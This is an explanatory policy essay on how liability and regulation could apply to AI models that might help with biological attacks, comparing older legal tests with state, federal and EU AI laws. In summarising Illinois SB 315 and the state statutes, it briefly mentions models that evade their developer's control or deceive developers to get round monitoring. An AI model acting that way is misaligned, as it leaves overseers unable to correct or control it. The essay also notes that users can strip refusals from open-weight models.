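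The developer could also argue that the murderer alone was responsible. Courts have accepted similar arguments for ordinary goods. For example, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. But in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The more a model's help resembles a dangerous material, the stronger the victims' case. Ramakrishnan thinks excusing developers from all liability for misuse is indefensible, but leaves open how far that liability should go.

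Liability may even make the danger harder to discover, because a developer that tests its model carefully creates evidence that a plaintiff can use to show it knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired evaluators could be personally liable.

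He doubts that these changes would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

### Four releases under four laws

Suppose developers release four models, each of which could give an attacker significant uplift, and no developer encourages misuse. The first is a general-purpose model that people can use only over the internet. The second is a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download. The third is a specialised model for designing proteins and other biological molecules, which a company sells to laboratories to run on their own computers. The fourth is a less restricted version of the first, available over the internet to researchers the developer has vetted.

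Only export law could apply directly to these models as it stands. For the other three, the table shows what would follow if legislators or courts carried the existing test over to AI:

| Release | Copyright | Gun law | Export law | Precursor law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Allowed | Allowed after a check on each user | Generally no licence, unless BIS sends another letter | Allowed with identity checks, records and reports |
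| **Open-weight model** | Allowed | Not allowed, since nobody checks who downloads it | Generally outside the rules once published | Only a weaker version allowed |
| **Biological design model** | Allowed if it has real lawful uses | Allowed after a check on the buyer | Depends on classification, destination and end user | Allowed for professionals with a plausible purpose |
| **Version for vetted users** | Allowed | Allowed, but the developer is easier to sue | Generally no licence, but another letter could exclude vetted foreigners | Allowed, but the developer is easier to prosecute |

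All four releases pass the copyright test, with or without vetting, because each model has substantial lawful uses. After *Cox*, the developer of the hosted model could read a user's plans for an attack and continue to serve him without becoming contributorily liable. That rule may be tolerable when the wrong is copying songs. The biological design model comes closest to failing because its uses are narrower, but designing medicines is a substantial one. A tool useful only for making a pathogen more dangerous would fail.

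Gun law gives two odd results for the open-weight model. Its developer could not comply with a duty to check each recipient, yet victims could not easily sue it for negligent entrustment, because that claim depends on what the supplier knew about a particular person. A developer that vets its users knows much more about each of them, so a court could more readily find that it had ignored a warning.

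Training a model to refuse dangerous questions would not be enough for the open-weight release to pass the gun-law test. In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court considered what a kit could readily become, and a skilled user can similarly convert a model by removing its refusals. A model that never learned the dangerous material is harder to convert. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Whether such a model passed would depend on how much time, skill and data it took to restore the missing material.

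Nearly all the demand for the biological design model would come from laboratories, so it would not face anything like the near-total ban on new machine guns.

Export law is most lenient towards publishing a model's weights, the only kind of release that the developer cannot monitor or recall, because it usually excludes published information. That exclusion makes sense for a scientific paper, but much less for a model that can do some of a scientist's work. The government has already made an exception to it for files that are ready to print a gun, so it could make another for dangerous weights.

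Selling the biological design model to a foreign buyer is clearly an export, because the buyer receives a file. The old control on weights might still have missed it. That control covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field after much less training. An order like the one in June could bar a Canadian virologist from the vetted version while admitting an American who had passed the same checks.

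Precursor law would treat a hosted model much like a chemical sold by a registered distributor, but limits on quantity would not work well because an attacker might need only a few answers, while a student might ask a thousand harmless questions. The closest equivalent to the EU's concentration limits would let a developer publish a weaker model, trained without the most dangerous material, and reserve the stronger one for professionals.

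Vetting makes the developer easier to prosecute under precursor law. If the developer learned that a vetted user was planning an attack, it would have "reasonable cause to believe" that he would misuse the model, and its managers could go to prison for continuing to supply him.

### Can anyone measure the danger well enough?

A law that applies only to dangerous models needs some way to identify them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer used in training, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It is the most direct kind, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

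Other industries do use numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

The model in the worked example would easily pass the British test. Its 500 added deaths a year, spread over eight billion people, give each person a risk of about one in 16 million. But the model also has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing an extra attack that kills 100,000 people. A limit on individual risk therefore leaves out much of what makes the model alarming. According to Koessler and colleagues, most risk thresholds combine several pairs of likelihood and severity. With such a threshold, a regulator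 could set a much lower probability limit for a very large disaster.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Regulators would use computation as a first filter, then require stronger safeguards when tests showed that a model had a specified ability. This is easier to apply, but much can still be disputed. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts consider uplift hard to measure because biological data vary and laboratory work requires hands-on knowledge.

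Developers' tests are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues note that studies differ in whom they count as a novice, which stages of an attack they include and what they use as a baseline. They cite a review that found no developer's model report met all of the review's standard criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They propose defining the participants, the attack and a "material" improvement before anyone sees the results. A law could require this to stop developers from moving the threshold after a bad result, but that would not show that the original threshold was right.

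These problems are serious for a law that depends on an exact estimate of expected deaths, but they matter less if regulators only have to decide whether the danger is great enough to justify a particular precaution. In the worked example, regulators need to know whether the model adds more than 100 expected deaths a year, so they don't need to know whether the number is 500 or 5,000.

The costs of the two errors also differ. Requiring an unnecessary safeguard wastes up to $500 million a year. In the worst cell of the first table, omitting the safeguard would result in 25,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $250 billion. This argument needs a limit, because an official could justify almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough disaster. Requiring test results that show real uplift would provide that limit.

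### Would resilience be a better use of the effort?

If dangerous models will spread anyway, governments might do better to prepare for attacks than to regulate developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond making models safe and limiting who has them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. For biology, this could mean detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling protective equipment and producing vaccines quickly.

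A Lawfare article makes a similar argument about protein language models, which design new proteins. Someone could use these models to design a pathogen, but scientists are also using them to discover medicines, so shutting them down would weaken the country's defences. The article recommends a regularly tested national system for making treatments quickly and approving them in emergencies.

In the worked example, suppose better preparation halved the deaths from each successful attack, from 100,000 to 50,000. Expected deaths would fall from 600 a year to 300. Preparation would save more lives than the safeguard, 300 a year compared with 250, because it also helps against attackers who never use the model. It would work equally well against natural epidemics and attackers who use an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

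Preparation also makes the safeguard less valuable. If preparation halves the deaths from each attack, the safeguard prevents 125 expected deaths a year. That is worth $1.25 billion, more than the safeguard's $500 million cost, so a careful developer should still install it. If preparation cut deaths by 90%, the safeguard would prevent only 25 expected deaths a year, worth $250 million, which is less than it costs. Preparation could therefore replace the safeguard in principle, but only if it were extremely effective.

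A country would need years to build that kind of protection, while a developer can add a filter in weeks. People would also die before any vaccine was ready. But a vaccine factory remains useful after open models catch up, when a filter on one company's model loses much of its value.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences and do not ask governments to choose between preparation and safeguards. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, builds its plan for biological risks around resilience but also recommends guardrails for frontier models. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists also favoured several layers of protection, including model safeguards and screening DNA orders. Governments would pay for most of the preparation and developers for most of the safeguards, so spending on one need not reduce spending on the other.

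## Which tests have AI laws and bills adopted?

No AI law depends on whether a model has substantial lawful uses, which was the test that protected the Betamax. Illinois law comes close to reversing that test, because a model must have many uses to be covered. The law applies only to models "designed for generality of output" that people can adapt to many tasks.

Legislators have borrowed more from chemical and export controls. The amount of computation used in training helps determine which models are covered, much as lists determine which chemicals and exports are controlled, and many legislators define the harm by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. They disagree mostly about what developers of covered models must do. Some laws only require developers to publish documents, while some bills would require them to get the government's permission.

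### The 2023 order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

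That is close to a legal test of uplift, since it concerns how much easier a task becomes for someone without training. It also resembles the later *VanDerStok* test for gun kits, because both cover what a product can easily become. Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as refusals that a user could remove.

A barrier to entry is hard to measure, so the order also set temporary numerical thresholds. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights, but they did not need permission to release a model.

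The lower threshold for biology mattered for specialised tools. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 20 times the biological threshold but a fiftieth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws that followed have no separate threshold for biology.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It concerned "critical harms" that such a model "caused or materially enabled". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

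A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. This would have applied negligence law before release and let the state's attorney general sue before anybody was hurt. The words "materially enabled" also made it harder for a developer to argue that a murderer who used its model was solely responsible. PLCAA lets gun makers make that argument against claims that a gun's design was defective.

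SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. Those sources included small open-weight models below the threshold for coverage. If one of them already gave a dangerous answer, the developer of a larger model that gave the same answer could apparently have relied on this exclusion.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a law that kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticised but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

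### Three states, one definition

That law was SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

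They also define catastrophic risk in virtually identical terms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

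- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy than the usual causation rule. Nobody has to show that a missing safeguard would probably have stopped an attack, because the definition determines which risks a developer must plan for, not who pays afterwards. But the laws don't define "material". In the worked example of a billion users, the model adds a 1 in 200 chance of a successful attack each year, and a developer could dispute whether that is enough.

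"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, while Biden's order addressed its effect on the user. The two can differ. Most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with help from the leading models, while a competent biologist might need only a routine answer at the right moment to succeed.

The states' exclusion for public information is narrower than SB 1047's because it covers only information available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend a release by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same answer, and the baseline for marginal risk is a world without foundation models. The exclusion also should not cover a model that assembles scattered facts into a plan, since the plan was never public.

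The original bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a criminal misused the model, the harm would count against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable result of that conduct, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

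Amendments in 2026 brought New York's act into line with California's, but law firms' summaries of it still differ. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists a 100-person threshold and a $100 million test for computing costs in New York's act, which seem to come from the earlier version.

The remaining differences concern duties and penalties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

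| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
| **Registration of large developers** | None | Every two years | Every year |
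| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What developers must do

The central duty in all three states is to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

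No official has to approve the framework. In Illinois, a developer can be fined for breaking its own rules, but it decides how demanding those rules are, so a developer that promises little is less likely to be fined. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement is closer to the registration of chemical distributors than to a licence. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not how dangerous its models are. Operating without a statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

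The annual audit is new in American law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but need not decide whether a model is safe. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

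The duty to report incidents is much weaker than its equivalent in precursor law. Under SB 315, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose dangerous model is stolen may therefore not have to report the theft under that heading until someone is hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been injured.

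SB 315 does not require AI companies to report suspicious users, even when a company blocks someone who seems to be planning a biological attack. European shops, by contrast, must report suspicious customers even if they turn them away. SB 315 would probably not have required a report on any of the five cases of worrying research that Anthropic described in September 2026.

The penalties are small. Three million dollars is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties. Victims can't sue under the Act and would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, in which the developer's published framework might help to show what the developer knew.

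Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they amount to a national standard. The second description fits better because the laws share the same thresholds and definition of risk. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

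### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the necessary high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria.

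The number is therefore a starting point that either side can challenge, whereas the state laws exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. The Commission's power to designate models also resembles its power to add to the reporting list for explosives precursors.

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that could significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify. Developers must test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

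Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

A code of practice published in July 2025 offers developers a voluntary way to show they comply. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is close to the wording of Biden's order. It also includes increasing the damage an attack could do, so help for experts counts too.

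Companies that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and may release a model only if they conclude that its risks are acceptable. They must justify that conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office. This comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring proof of safety before release, though each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

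### Voluntary review in Washington

Federal policy relies on developers' cooperation before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

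This trigger has the advantage of measuring what a model can do. But the threshold is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether a model meets it. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at helping make biological weapons would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

The arrangement closely resembles the 30-day review of sensitive encryption products, except that encryption exporters have to submit theirs.

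The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. This requirement is legally consistent with the order, because the disclaimer limits only that section and Commerce relied on its separate export powers. But a developer that read the order as a promise of no licensing would have been wrong.

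In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary controls (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. This would bring in auditors a year earlier than Illinois requires, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

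### The three federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the administration's practice is much stricter than the text of its June order.

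The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and that larger developers had more duties under it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that large developers would have been certified merely for following a framework they had chosen. A licensed outside organisation would have judged whether the very largest developers' safety practices were good enough. The Commerce Secretary could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

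That version licensed the organisations that checked developers, but did not license the models themselves. It used the same 10^26 threshold as the states, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and would have stopped them from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

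The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. For a developer, having to meet these standards would be much like needing a licence.

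The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, this liability would fit a model that attacks a hospital's network by itself much better than a model that answers a murderer's questions, because the murderer commits the killing. For biological weapons, the draft's testing and safety standards would probably matter more than its liability rule.

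None of these proposals clearly carries forward SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care. Congress is mostly choosing among outside checks, binding standards and permission.

### Are the triggers arbitrary?

The measures already issued, enacted or vetoed follow a fairly consistent pattern:

| | Trigger | How severity is defined | Duty before release | Closest older test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 order** | Dangerous capability, with temporary computation thresholds | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Report plans and test results | What a gun kit can readily become |
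| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | Take reasonable care, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Negligence |
| **California, New York, Illinois** | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Publish a report, with a risk assessment from large developers | Lists, registration and records for precursors |
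| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Large-scale harm, with no number | Assess and reduce risks, and under the code judge them acceptable | EU precursor lists that officials can extend |
| **June 2026 order** | Classified test of hacking ability | None | None, but developers may offer early access | Encryption review |

Computation is the most common trigger and the easiest to criticise. Newsom's objection still applies to the law he signed. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers and stay below the threshold. A specialised biological model such as Evo 2 also falls below it, and might fall outside the state laws anyway because it is not general enough. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require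 further legislation.

The revenue test creates another gap, because a start-up with billions in investment but few sales could release a frontier model in Illinois without a safety framework or an audit. A developer that gives its weights away could do the same, although it would be the least able to correct a mistake after release.

The argument for computation thresholds is that regulators need some way to decide which models to test, and Koessler and colleagues gave thresholds that role. The argument is strongest when the duty is light. If a harmless model crosses California's threshold, its developer only has to publish some documents. Under a licensing law with the same threshold, the developer might have to wait for approval, so a crude trigger would do more damage. A better count of operations would not help with dangerous models below the threshold. To cover those, a law needs a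 capability test or a power to designate them.

The casualty figures are less of a problem than they look, because they define which disasters developers should plan for. A developer can assess the risk of a pandemic without predicting whether it would kill 49 people or 51. The figures do not determine whether a developer is liable, unlike the threshold in SB 3444, the Illinois bill for a liability shield.

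### Are the duties too weak?

Other critics accept the triggers but think the duties do too little. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act for its attention to catastrophic risk. But he told Roll Call that it fell short of what was needed and didn't justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the July bill does little to establish the office that would run it.

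Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Until the standards for deciding which models to stop were in place, the government could stop models without them, a problem that Anthropic and its customers had already faced in June.
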